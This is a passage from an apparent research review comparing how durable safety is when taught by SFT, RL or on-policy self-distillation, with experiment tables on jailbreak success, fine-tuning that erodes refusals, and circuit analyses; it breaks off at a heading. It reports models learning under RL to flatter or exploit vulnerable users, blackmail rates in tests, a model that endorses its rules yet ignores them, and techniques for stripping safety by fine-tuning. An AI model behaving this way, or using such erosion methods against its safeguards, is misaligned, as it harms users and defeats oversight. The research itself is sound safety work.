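Prefix-SFT had the lowest rate of misaligned answers before the retraining and the highest rate after it. Among the other three models, those that generalized better also stayed safer, so the two properties may often go together. But measuring generalization can't replace testing durability. If it could, we would expect imitated safety to last longer than safety learned by RL on the jailbreak where *Think-Reflect-Revise* found SFT 31 points ahead.

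## Experiments that vary the later training instead of the safety training

In He and colleagues' misalignment experiment, safety learned through GRPO outlasted safety learned through SFT when the later training used insecure code, but training on harmless reasoning examples weakened neither. Whether the two methods differed therefore depended on the later training. Other researchers have studied this effect directly by starting from one model and varying the later training.

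### Mathematics taught by RL and by SFT

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is RL on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check whether an answer is right. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, Amazon, 2025) compared how RLVR and SFT affect safety.

They begin with a theory in which a model first picks a path $r$, meaning a general way of answering the prompt $x$, and then writes the answer. Each path has a probability $g_x(r)$ of succeeding and a probability $s_x(r)$ of being safe. If RL includes a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model, the best possible policy is

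$$p^\star(r \mid x) \propto p_{ref}(r \mid x)\,w_x(r), \qquad w_x(r) = e^{g_x(r)/\beta}$$

RL therefore favours paths that succeed and ignores whether they are safe. The resulting change in safety satisfies

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[s_x] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{ref}}[s_x]\right| \le \frac{\left|\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{ref}}(s_x,\, w_x)\right|}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{ref}}[w_x]}$$

If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. Suppose a model's code passes its tests half the time, and 80% of its answers are safe whether or not they pass. RL eliminates the failures and leaves safety at 80%. If instead 60% of the passing answers and all of the failing ones are safe, safety still starts at 80%, but RL lowers it to 60%.

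Cho and colleagues also derive a worst-case bound on the change in safety rate, equal to the square root of the chi-squared divergence (another measure of distance) between the new policy and the old one. This bound is often too loose to be useful. In the coding example it equals 1, and a safety rate can never change by more than 1.

A more serious limitation is that the theory treats each prompt separately. Mathematics training gives no reward for answers to requests for help with a crime, so the formula predicts no change in those answers. But a real network uses the same weights for both kinds of prompt, so mathematics training can damage refusals.

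The measurements don't depend on the theory. Cho and colleagues tested models on 1,418 harmful requests from five collections, before and after training. On average, RL lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, and SFT raised it by 24.75 points. Only Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct went through both. The table shows its rate of harmful answers on each collection and its score on the AIME mathematics competition.

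| Model | BeaverTails | Hate speech | Controversial topics | Physical safety | Other harmful questions | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 16% | 10% | 13.3% |
| After RL | 15.7% | 6.7% | 2.5% | 14% | 12% | 16.7% |
| After SFT (OpenThinker-32B) | 27.5% | 5.6% | 5.0% | 35% | 33% | 60.0% |
| After SFT (s1.1-32B) | 50.3% | 20.2% | 30.0% | 29% | 45% | 53.3% |

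SFT did more damage than RL. Over all 1,418 requests, the rate of harmful answers rose by about 4 points after RL, compared with 15 in OpenThinker and 34 in s1.1, the two SFT models. But the SFT models also learned more. By Cho and colleagues' scores, they solved 14 and 12 more AIME problems out of 30 after training, while the RL model solved one more. Other groups had trained both SFT models with their own data and settings, and the learning rate alone can determine whether SFT causes severe forgetting or very little.

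The average improvement after RL is also misleading. It comes entirely from two runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialist model that answered about 60% of the requests harmfully before RL and so had little safety to lose. In the other four RL runs, the harmful rate rose by between 0.6 and 4.0 points. These losses are small, even for a model that learned a good deal. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 64.6% to 78.2% on a set of competition problems while its harmful rate rose by 2.6 points. But it was a pretrained model, so this run is weak evidence of how well deliberate safety training would have survived.

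### The objective and the amount of training

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) changed only the training objective and kept the subject matter and training settings the same. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on mathematics, engineering, law or cybersecurity, and then tried five kinds of jailbreak prompt. The table shows the attacks' success rates, averaged over all the amounts of training tested.

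| Objective | Difference from SFT | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| Inoculation prompting | Half the prompts openly ask for a bad behaviour | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | A label in the prompt marks the answer as safe or unsafe | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| DPO | Pairs of better and worse answers | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
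| ORPO | SFT combined with such pairs | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| KL-regularized | A penalty for moving away from the starting model | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |

The differences between objectives depended strongly on the amount of training, which these averages don't show. After 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, the model was about equally easy to jailbreak under every objective, but after 200,000 to 400,000 tokens the objectives differed widely. On mathematics, attack success rose fastest with SFT and DPO, and was lowest with ORPO. Inoculation prompting and the KL penalty also slowed the rise.

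The models that stayed safer had sometimes learned less. After 800,000 tokens of grade-school mathematics, attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time against the ORPO model and 9.3% against the inoculated one, but the ORPO model solved only 60.0% of the test problems, while the inoculated model solved 73.5%. ORPO also had an advantage over SFT, because some of the rejected answers in its training pairs were unsafe. That can't fully explain why ORPO stayed safer, since DPO used unsafe rejected answers too and did about as badly as SFT.

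The ranking also depends on how one measures safety. Vennemeyer and colleagues gave the models personality questions designed to detect narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, the SFT, DPO and inoculated models gave more answers typical of these traits, while the ORPO and KL-regularized models showed no significant change. So inoculation prompting helped against jailbreaks but not against this drift. The jailbreak evidence for the KL penalty is inconsistent. They describe the penalty as limiting the rise in attack success, but in their table it has the highest average attack success on mathematics. That average includes smaller amounts of training, where they say the objectives differed little, but including them should only shrink a late advantage, not reverse it.

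Even a small amount of later training can weaken safety. Guo and colleagues used full fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, chosen because their gradients conflicted least with safety. Attacks then succeeded more than 52% of the time, whichever safety training the model had received. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested six objectives, but none was on-policy RL, so their results can't confirm or contradict the Amazon result. They also used only LoRA, which protected safety better than full fine-tuning in Guo and colleagues' earlier comparison.

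### Alignment first, capability RL afterwards

AI labs often teach alignment by next-token prediction and then use RL to improve capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested how much of the alignment survives the RL, and their results differ.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment on a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 synthetic documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems choose the aligned action. They trained a second copy on documents in which AI systems choose the misaligned action, and gave a third copy no such midtraining. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

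The documents still affected answers to multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios. The copy with aligned documents scored highest and the copy with misaligned documents scored lowest. The gap was smaller than in the earlier study that supplied the documents, where the corresponding scores were about 75% and 60%. The gap was smaller still on textbook-based questions, which resembled the documents less.

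Most of the difference between the effects of the two kinds of document was gone in the chat tests, which covered deception, blackmail and compliance with OpenAI's behaviour specification, among other things. The two midtrained copies scored about the same on all but two tests, and on one of those the copy trained on misaligned documents did better. Both midtrained copies did at least as well as the copy without midtraining, so extra exposure to the subject of alignment may have mattered more than how the AI systems in the documents behaved. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

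Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during RL, even though the RL tasks had nothing to do with safety. Outside the multiple-choice questions, further RL changed the scores more than the choice of documents did. It isn't clear that RL erased an effect on conversations, however, because the documents may never have influenced behaviour that far from their own scenarios. In that case, their effect failed to generalize rather than failed to last.

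Anthropic's result is more encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model and then gave them all the same RL:

1. SFT on generic chat and agent data.
2. Documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave), then the same generic SFT.
3. The constitution documents, then high-quality SFT on harmlessness.
4. The constitution documents, then SFT on questions about the model's values and beliefs.

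The versions that were more aligned before RL stayed more aligned throughout it, both in avoiding misbehaviour and in behaving admirably. The effect may have been large. In a related experiment without the later RL, training on constitution documents and stories about well-behaved AI systems lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

But Kutasov and colleagues ran this RL only on environments that target harmlessness, so it was more a second round of safety training than a test of whether safety survives other kinds of training. The gains might not survive months of RL on code. Kutasov and colleagues make no claim about environments that encourage reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

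The two companies also used different documents and different tests, so their results don't contradict each other. An experiment that changes only the later stage is more informative. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens about a charter for assigning work by qualifications and fairness, regardless of price. They then taught it the task with 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples didn't show whether the model should follow the charter or pick the lowest price.

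When the researchers tested the model on cases where the two motives conflict, it followed the charter 90% of the time. They then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by ones in which the cheapest crew beat the charter's choice. After this fine-tuning, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still recall the rules and endorsed them in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

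Replacing SFT with RL also weakened the charter's influence, even though the reward didn't contradict the charter. Baines and colleagues compared the two methods on a Gemma 4 model that answered without reasoning first. After SFT on the ambiguous cases, the model that had read about the charter followed it 34 points more often than a control model did. After GRPO on ambiguous cases, the difference was only 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew, perhaps because comparing prices was an easier way to earn the reward. When the model could reason before answering, RL reduced the charter's influence only slightly. The model often used ideas from the charter in its reasoning, and sometimes quoted it word for word, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

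Here, later training with SFT preserved more of what the model had already learned than later training with RL did, the opposite of the result in the Amazon experiments. The comparison comes from one artificial task, and most conditions had a single run. Still, it is a reason not to assume that RL always preserves earlier learning.

### Rewards that favour harm

A reward based on user satisfaction can directly favour harmful behaviour, unlike a mathematics reward. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO, using ratings from simulated users as the reward. Half of the users wanted support for a bad decision, such as drinking to cope with work, or wanted the model to share their politics. The other half wanted sound advice or a balanced answer. The researchers measured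 how much more a model encouraged or flattered the first half than the second.

Larger models exploited users less in a therapy setting (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84), but more in a general advice setting (+0.81) and in political conversations (+0.72). The researchers made the advice setting more like therapy by casting the model as a therapist, stating that the user was vulnerable and removing clues from the user's writing style. This moved the correlation close to the one for therapy. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning, but they also seem better at noticing and exploiting a subtle hint about what the user wants to hear.

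Model size alone doesn't explain the protection in therapy. Two 7-billion-parameter base models without safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size exploited them little or not at all. Prior safety training therefore limited what RL could teach in that setting. In the other two settings, the evidence that things got worse comes from comparing models of different sizes. Eshuijs and colleagues compared chat models with base models only in therapy, so it is unknown whether safety training itself ever increased exploitation.

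They attribute the protection to the fact that on-policy RL can reinforce only what the model already writes. Each run generated 3,000 answers, half of them to users who wanted the harmful response. If a model gave that response one time in ten, RL would have about 150 examples to reward. If it did so one time in 10,000, and that rate didn't change, the chance of getting even one example would be 14%. SFT on harmful answers doesn't have this limit, because somebody else supplies the text. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that SFT would bypass the protection, but they didn't test this.

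If they are right, the shallow safety that Qi and colleagues described could survive some kinds of RL quite well. A model that almost never starts a harmful answer gives RL almost no harmful answers to reward, even if it would readily finish one. But the same model could lose its safety after a few SFT updates on harmful examples.

But a low rate of harm before RL doesn't guarantee protection. Three Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all began the therapy runs with no measurable exploitation. The 4-billion-parameter model stayed that way for half the training, then changed sharply and ended up worse than the two smaller models. People can also use RL to remove a model's safety on purpose, as Microsoft reported in February 2026.

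### Choosing the later stage for a fair test

Suppose one developer teaches a model safety by SFT and then runs RL on mathematics, while another teaches safety by RL and then fine-tunes on written solutions. If the first model stays safer, safety learned by imitation will seem more durable. But the Amazon results suggest that the first model could stay safer even if both had learned safety in the same way. Any comparison of SFT-taught and RL-taught safety must therefore use the same later training for both models, including the same data, objective, learning rate and length.

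The experiment must also include more than one later training stage, because the ranking can change, as it did for Perin and colleagues' Llama models between mathematics training and the obedience attack. The stages should differ in strength as well as type, since Sheikh's drilled models lost far more at a higher learning rate.

Whether safety taught by SFT or by RL is easier to erase could likewise depend on the later training. Later RL mainly tests how rarely a model produces harmful answers on its own, while later SFT on harmful text tests how the model changes when the training supplies those answers. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. He et al. made the closest comparison so far but used only SFT as the later training, so how the two kinds of safety compare under later RL has not been measured.

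## Imitating a teacher on the student's own outputs

In He and colleagues' misalignment experiment, the GRPO models' safety may have lasted longer because of the reward or because the models learned from their own text. On-policy distillation can separate these explanations because the student also learns from its own text, but a teacher grades every token of it.

| Method | Who writes the training text | What the student learns from |
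|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's answers | Teacher | The teacher's words |
| On-policy distillation | Student | The teacher's probabilities for each next token |
| RL | Student | A score for the answer |

### The objective and one update

The student $\pi_\theta$ writes an answer $y$ to the request $x$ without seeing the safety policy $c$. The teacher $\pi_T$ then reads the request, the policy and the student's partial answer, and gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training minimizes the difference, added up over the answer:

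$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

This version uses reverse KL. Some researchers use forward KL or an average of the two, and the method is still on-policy as long as the student generates $y$.

Suppose someone asks for help forging a prescription, and the student usually complies. The table shows the first token of the answer, with all other words grouped together.

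| First token | Student | Teacher | $\ln(\text{student}/\text{teacher})$ | Push on the token's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.70 | 0.02 | 3.56 | −0.94 |
| "I" (as in "I can't") | 0.20 | 0.90 | −1.50 | +0.74 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.22 | +0.20 |

The KL divergence here is 2.21 nats. One training step changes each token's score (the number the model turns into a probability) in proportion to the student's probability for that token, multiplied by the difference between the KL and the token's log ratio. For "Sure" that is 0.70 × (2.21 − 3.56), or −0.94, so "Sure" becomes less likely and "I" more likely.

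If the student starts its answer with "Sure", the teacher also scores what follows. With the policy in its context, the teacher may assign a higher probability to "but I can't help with that" than to "here's how", which trains the student to recover from a bad start. Ordinary SFT on refusals doesn't train this. GRPO needs at least one better answer in the group to learn from, whereas imitating the teacher needs only a single answer, even one that complies with the harmful request.

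### Self-distillation from demonstrations

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a general form of this method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). The teacher is the student model with a worked example in its prompt, so SDFT needs neither a stronger model nor a reward function. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them when given the matching example. With the example in its prompt, the model was also closer to the original model (0.68 nats) than a model trained on the examples with SFT was (1.26 nats).

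Models trained with SDFT learned three skills better than models trained with SFT and forgot less, although Joshi and colleagues later found that carefully tuned SFT can match SDFT's retention. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether the good teacher alone explained the improvement. They trained students on fixed text from the same teacher, either by SFT or by matching the teacher's full probabilities. Both methods did better than SFT on the original examples but worse than SDFT. The comparison with probability matching is more informative because the student got guidance as detailed as in SDFT, and the only difference was that the teacher wrote the text instead of the student.

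They then taught one model the three skills in sequence. With SDFT, the earlier skills stayed largely intact, while with SFT each skill declined once training on the next one began. Each sequence used one method throughout, so the earlier skills may have survived because later training with SDFT was gentler, not because SDFT had taught them. The theory in *Learning without Overwriting* supports this explanation. It predicts that further SFT drives old correct solutions towards zero probability when they conflict with the new task, while further self-distillation changes fewer parameters and leaves those solutions usable.

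SDFT depends on the model's ability to learn from its prompt, so on science questions a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with SDFT than with SFT, while the 7B and 14B models did better by four and seven points. SDFT also takes about four times as long as SFT. Students sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text..." even though they had not been given any text. Shenfeld and colleagues also had trouble using SDFT to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons first.

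They also showed that on-policy distillation is a kind of RL. With reverse KL, its gradient equals, on average, that of RL with the reward

$$r(y, x, c) = \ln \pi(y \mid x, c) - \ln \pi_k(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the current student. In the prescription example, "Sure" earns −3.56 and "I" earns +1.50. What separates on-policy distillation from ordinary RL is therefore where the reward comes from and how detailed it is. GRPO usually gives one score to a whole answer, based on an outside judgement, while distillation scores each token by how well it fits the teacher.

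### OPSA and the cost of safety

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to refusals. The "safety tax" is the reasoning ability that a model loses when it learns to be safe. In OPSA, the paper's method, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student with an extra instruction. For harmful requests, the instruction says that the request is harmful and that the teacher must refuse briefly. For benign requests, it says to help without adding warnings. The teacher doesn't have to apply a policy, because each request has already been labelled.

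An instruction can make the student safer only if it first makes the teacher safer. Fu and colleagues measured the "teacher flip rate", the share of harmful requests for which an instruction changed an unsafe answer into a safe one. For Qwen3-0.6B, the flip rate was 11% with a mild instruction and 77.5% with the strictest. Instructions with higher flip rates produced safer students in all three models they tested this way.

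The main experiment compared OPSA with two kinds of SFT, using requests from the same dataset. In the first, SafeChain, the model trains on reasoning traces from an external teacher with 70 billion parameters. In the second, ThinkSafe, the model is instructed to refuse and writes its own refusals, a classifier removes the unsafe ones, and the model then trains on the remaining text, which stays fixed during training. The safety score is 100 minus the average of five error rates, three for harmful answers and two for refusing harmless requests. The reasoning score is the average score on five mathematics, science and coding tests.

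| Model | Safety: before | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA | Reasoning: before | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.8 | 71.0 | 82.7 | 88.2 | 51.7 | 39.1 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.4 | 75.2 | 89.9 | 92.9 | 71.4 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.3 | 79.3 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 84.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.8 | 68.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 61.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
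| R1-Distill-8B | 67.0 | 78.9 | 90.8 | 93.1 | 73.0 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

OPSA scored higher than ThinkSafe on safety and reasoning in every model, by an average of 4.0 and 3.0 points respectively. The safety gain was largest in the smallest models and almost disappeared in Qwen3-8B, which gave slightly more harmful answers when trained with OPSA than with ThinkSafe but refused fewer harmless requests. Qwen3-1.7B gave fewer harmful answers with OPSA than with ThinkSafe (3.9% versus 13.8%) but refused more harmless requests (11.9% versus 4.6%).

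ThinkSafe and OPSA differ in two ways besides who wrote the text. ThinkSafe's student learns from one sampled word at each position, while OPSA's learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible word. OPSA's teacher is also instructed to be helpful on benign requests, and ThinkSafe has no such instruction. Either difference could account for some of the gain.

Fu and colleagues had Qwen3-0.6B answer 500 harmful requests and measured the KL divergence between the teacher and the original model at each token position. The divergence was highest within the first ten tokens and had declined by about the thirtieth, with peaks at words such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly". OPSA's training concentrates on these early tokens because a token on which teacher and student agree produces almost no update. SFT gives every token of a refusal the same weight, and ThinkSafe's student still differed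 noticeably from the teacher on the early tokens.

OPSA's safety may not be durable, because its training focuses mostly on the first few tokens, and Qi and colleagues found that safety which depends on those tokens is easy to remove. However, OPSA also did very well when attackers supplied the opening of a harmful answer. Such attacks succeeded 14.3% of the time against R1-Distill-1.5B after ThinkSafe and 3.6% after OPSA, and they never succeeded against the two larger Qwen models. So OPSA's students seem to have learned to recover from a bad opening as well as to avoid one. Fu and colleagues also tested the models against several jailbreaks, with mixed results for the most adaptive one, but the comparisons don't include any further training.

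### Training a written policy into the weights

In *PolicyAlign*, the teacher does have to apply a policy. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, start from a document such as a usage guideline or a regulation and proceed in four steps:

1. A strong language model reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it.
2. The model to be trained answers each request twice, once with the policy in its prompt and once without.
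3. The researchers keep the requests where the policy makes the most difference, measured by how much more probable the student finds its own answer than the policy-guided one.
4. The student answers those requests without the policy, and reverse KL pulls it towards a teacher that can see it.

They compared the result with putting the policy in the prompt, SFT on safe answers from the strong model, and GRPO using a reward model that is given the policy. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Attack success is the average over four tests, and "harmless requests answered" is measured on requests that sound dangerous but aren't.

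| Method | Attack success | Harmless requests answered | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 94.4% | 43.8% |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 44.9% |
| SFT | 8.0% | 81.6% | 38.0% |
| GRPO with the policy | 7.5% | 82.0% | 43.6% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 44.6% |

PolicyAlign also had the lowest attack success in the other two models. The three trained models in the table are about equally safe, but only SFT reduced general ability much. GRPO and PolicyAlign get their training signal in different ways, but both train on the model's own text. This suggests that the source of the text, rather than the reward, determines how much ability a model loses. The evidence is confounded because the SFT answers came from another model, so the teacher differed as well.

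The student ended up safer than the same model with the policy in its prompt, probably because the teacher doesn't stay fixed. Wu and colleagues update the teacher as a moving average of the student, so it becomes safer as the student does.

Distilling from a teacher prompted with a written policy can also make the student less helpful. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images and text, as the teacher, with a safety constitution in its prompt. The student became safer, but a judge preferred its helpfulness to the original model's only 25% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. GRPO reached similar safety on the same test with a helpfulness score of 50.7%, though on another test it refused about half of the safe requests. The constitution made the teacher's answers shorter and more uniform, and training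 with reverse KL made the student's answers even more uniform. Adding forward KL kept the answers varied but removed most of the safety gain.

On-policy text is usually close to what the model would naturally write, but a student can gradually drift into a template of its own. This matters for durability because Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues found that stock refusals were the easiest to erase. Wen and colleagues fix the drift by first running supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of constitution-guided and ordinary answers, so their final method is not purely on-policy distillation.

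Neither PolicyAlign's main experiments nor the pilot study of the constitution tested safety after further training.

### Fewer prompts and fewer tokens

Two later methods try to isolate the part of the teacher's signal that concerns safety. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) creates a teacher without giving it any instruction. It finds the direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing and adds it at every token, so the teacher refuses everything, including harmless requests. The student then learns only from 50 vocabulary entries that this change makes much more likely, such as "illegal" and "unethical". Training with 100 harmful prompts lowered attack success against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 4.6% to 1.5% without reducing general ability, but against Llama-3-8B-Instruct it fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%.

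Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, had the teacher finish answers that an untrained student had begun. The longer the student's part was, the less often the teacher could steer the answer back to safety. EOPSA therefore starts with answers of 128 tokens and allows longer ones once the teacher can steer at least three quarters of them back to safety. It also ignores differences in style, which made up about half of the KL divergence among the tokens with the strongest signal, and trains on roughly 2% of tokens.

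On Qwen3-1.7B, EOPSA's average rate of safe answers was 91.2%, compared with 88.7% for OPSA and 83.7% for GRPO. The same experiments cast some doubt on OPSA's reasoning advantage. Liu and colleagues found that ThinkSafe and OPSA left this model with almost the same reasoning score (60.3% and 59.9%), whereas Fu and colleagues had found OPSA more than four points ahead on different tests. OPSA again resisted harmful requests better than ThinkSafe, but it also refused more harmless ones.

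Training on so few tokens might leave safety easy to overwrite, or it might make the change so specific that unrelated training doesn't affect it. The main experiments on SafeSteer and EOPSA can't distinguish these possibilities because they measure safety only right after safety training. Like the results for OPSA and PolicyAlign, they show how much reasoning ability a model loses when it is made safer. None of the four methods has been tested for whether the safety lasts through further training.

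### What a durability test would separate

Wu and colleagues' three trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B are nearly suitable for a durability test. Suppose all three went through the same later training, and the SFT copy lost much more of its safety than the GRPO copy. If the on-policy distillation copy held up as well as the GRPO copy, the cause would be whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text, and a developer could get durable safety from a teacher without building a reward model. If it lost as much safety as the SFT copy, the cause would be the reward. A result in between would mean that both matter. The SFT answers would have to come from the same teacher used for distillation, since otherwise the difference in teachers could also be a cause.

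On-policy distillation is itself a form of RL, so "the reward" here would mean only an outside judgement of a whole answer, not token-by-token agreement with a teacher. Such a judgement leaves the model free to find its own way of being safe.

Part of this test has been run on other distillation methods. *Can Native Safety Travel?* used SafeLM as the teacher for both its on-policy and off-policy students. SafeLM's developers had built safety into its pretraining by rewriting unsafe web pages as safe or educational text. Another student learned on-policy from an ordinary model that had become safe only in post-training. All the students started as SmolLM2-1.7B, and the table shows the average success rate of attacks before and after the students were trained on grade-school mathematics.

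| How the student learned safety | Before mathematics | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT on safety and instruction data | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Off-policy, from the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| On-policy, from the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| On-policy, from the post-trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% |

On-policy distillation trains a student on its own outputs, but with the post-trained teacher, the resulting safety was no more durable than safety from ordinary SFT. That teacher may have had little to pass on. Safety pretraining had strongly reduced the probability that a model would continue a harmful text with harmful words, while post-training had hardly changed it. An on-policy student can learn only what its teacher does differently from the student. Most developers who distil a policy use a post-trained teacher.

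The comparison between the on-policy and off-policy students isn't perfectly controlled either. The on-policy students used reverse KL, the off-policy students used forward KL, and every distilled student also had some ordinary SFT mixed in. The study didn't include a student trained with RL, so the results can't show whether RL would have done even better.

The on-policy advantage was smaller in larger students from another model family. After the mathematics training, attacks succeeded 11.9% of the time on the on-policy Llama-3-8B student and 16.7% of the time on the one given ordinary safety training. The advantage also depended on the later training data. When a tenth of the mathematics examples were replaced with harmful ones, the 1.7B on-policy student gave harmful answers to 51.0% of a separate set of requests, against 57.4% for the ordinary student. When a fifth or more were replaced,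 there was no real difference. In He and colleagues' misalignment experiment, by contrast, the GRPO models had an advantage after training on the harmful data but not after training on the harmless data. If both results hold up, training on a student's own text and training with a reward may protect against different kinds of later training.

Other evidence on the source of the text is mixed. In a small test on Qwen3-8B by He and colleagues, safety learned through SFT, apparently on the model's own safe answers, lasted about as well as safety learned through GRPO. This suggests that the source of the text matters more than the reward. But *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), which changed only who wrote the text while teaching reasoning, found that on-policy students' advantage on harder versions of a number puzzle did not reliably survive later RL. Later training on self-written text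 can also wear down a model's safety, as *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports for repeated rounds of self-distillation on benign data.

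## Measurements inside the model

A difference in how SFT and RL store safety might explain why one sometimes outlasts the other. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that transforms the information at each position. Both add their results to a running internal state, and the state after the last layer determines the next token. A circuit is the set of components that a particular behaviour depends on.

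### How much of a circuit survives new training

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* compares a model's circuit before and after training on science questions. The model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, has 576 attention heads. To find the ones that matter for chemistry questions, the researchers used pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as which letter marks the right answer. They ran the model on the first prompt while mixing in the activity that each head $h$ had shown on the second:

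$$\tilde a_h = (1-m_h)\,a_h^{(1)} + m_h\,a_h^{(2)}$$

A mask value $m_h$ of 0 leaves the head alone, and a value of 1 replaces its activity completely. The search adjusts only the masks, to minimize

$$-\log P(y^{(2)} \mid x^{(1)}, \tilde a) + \lambda \sum_h m_h$$

The first term is small when replacing the activity makes the model give the second prompt's answer $y^{(2)}$. The second term penalizes replacing many heads. The heads whose masks end near 1 form the circuit.

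The researchers ran this search on the original model, an SFT model and an RL model. The last column of the table gives the overlap that a random set of heads of the same size would have.

| Model | Heads in the circuit | Share of the original circuit's heads still in it | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 297 | – | – |
| SFT | about 265 | 52% | 46% |
| RL | about 296 | 68% | 51% |

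RL kept more of the original circuit than SFT did, but the share SFT kept was only six points above chance. Either SFT replaced most of the circuit or the search doesn't reliably find the same heads each time. The paper doesn't compare two searches of the same model, so it's hard to tell which. At low scores on the new task, SFT and RL had disrupted the circuit about equally, but at the highest scores RL kept 15.8 points more of it.

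According to the paper, the researchers trained the RL model first with SFT and then with a variant of GRPO. If the search is reliable, RL must have brought back heads that SFT had dropped.

The RL model also forgot less than the SFT model, although its KL divergence from the original was larger. This fits poorly with the idea that KL predicts forgetting, but doesn't directly contradict it, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task, while this study measured it on the old ones. KL also counts every change in a model's output probabilities, including changes in wording that leave an answer correct. The evidence for the circuit explanation is also incomplete, because the researchers found the circuit with chemistry questions, not with tasks that test the old abilities whose loss it is supposed to explain.

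A cleaner comparison also found that RL reuses more of the original model. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained SFT and RL copies of the same base models on identical data. They described the models' internal activity with a shared dictionary of features, which are patterns of activity that recur across texts. The base and trained models shared most features. SFT added many that were nearly unique to the trained model and dropped some of the base model's, while RL mostly changed the strength of existing ones.

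Shi and colleagues tested whether a small set of these features explains RL's better generalization. Strengthening 16 of them let the 7-billion-parameter base model answer 56% of the science questions it had previously got wrong. Any intervention could only raise this score, because the model had already failed every question in the set.

Differences like these may also reflect chance in training. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, repeated the same SFT on Qwen3-1.7B with different random seeds. They measured how much the models differed in which features tended to be active together, from 0 (the same strongest links) to 1 (none in common). The SFT copies were 0.057 to 0.061 from the starting model and 0.034 to 0.038 from each other. The copies trained with GRPO, an RL method, had learned their task but were no farther from the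 starting model than from each other. This fits the idea that RL changes little, though the change may also have been too small to detect. The result also means that one SFT run and one RL run aren't enough to show that the two methods build different circuits.

### Where refusals are computed

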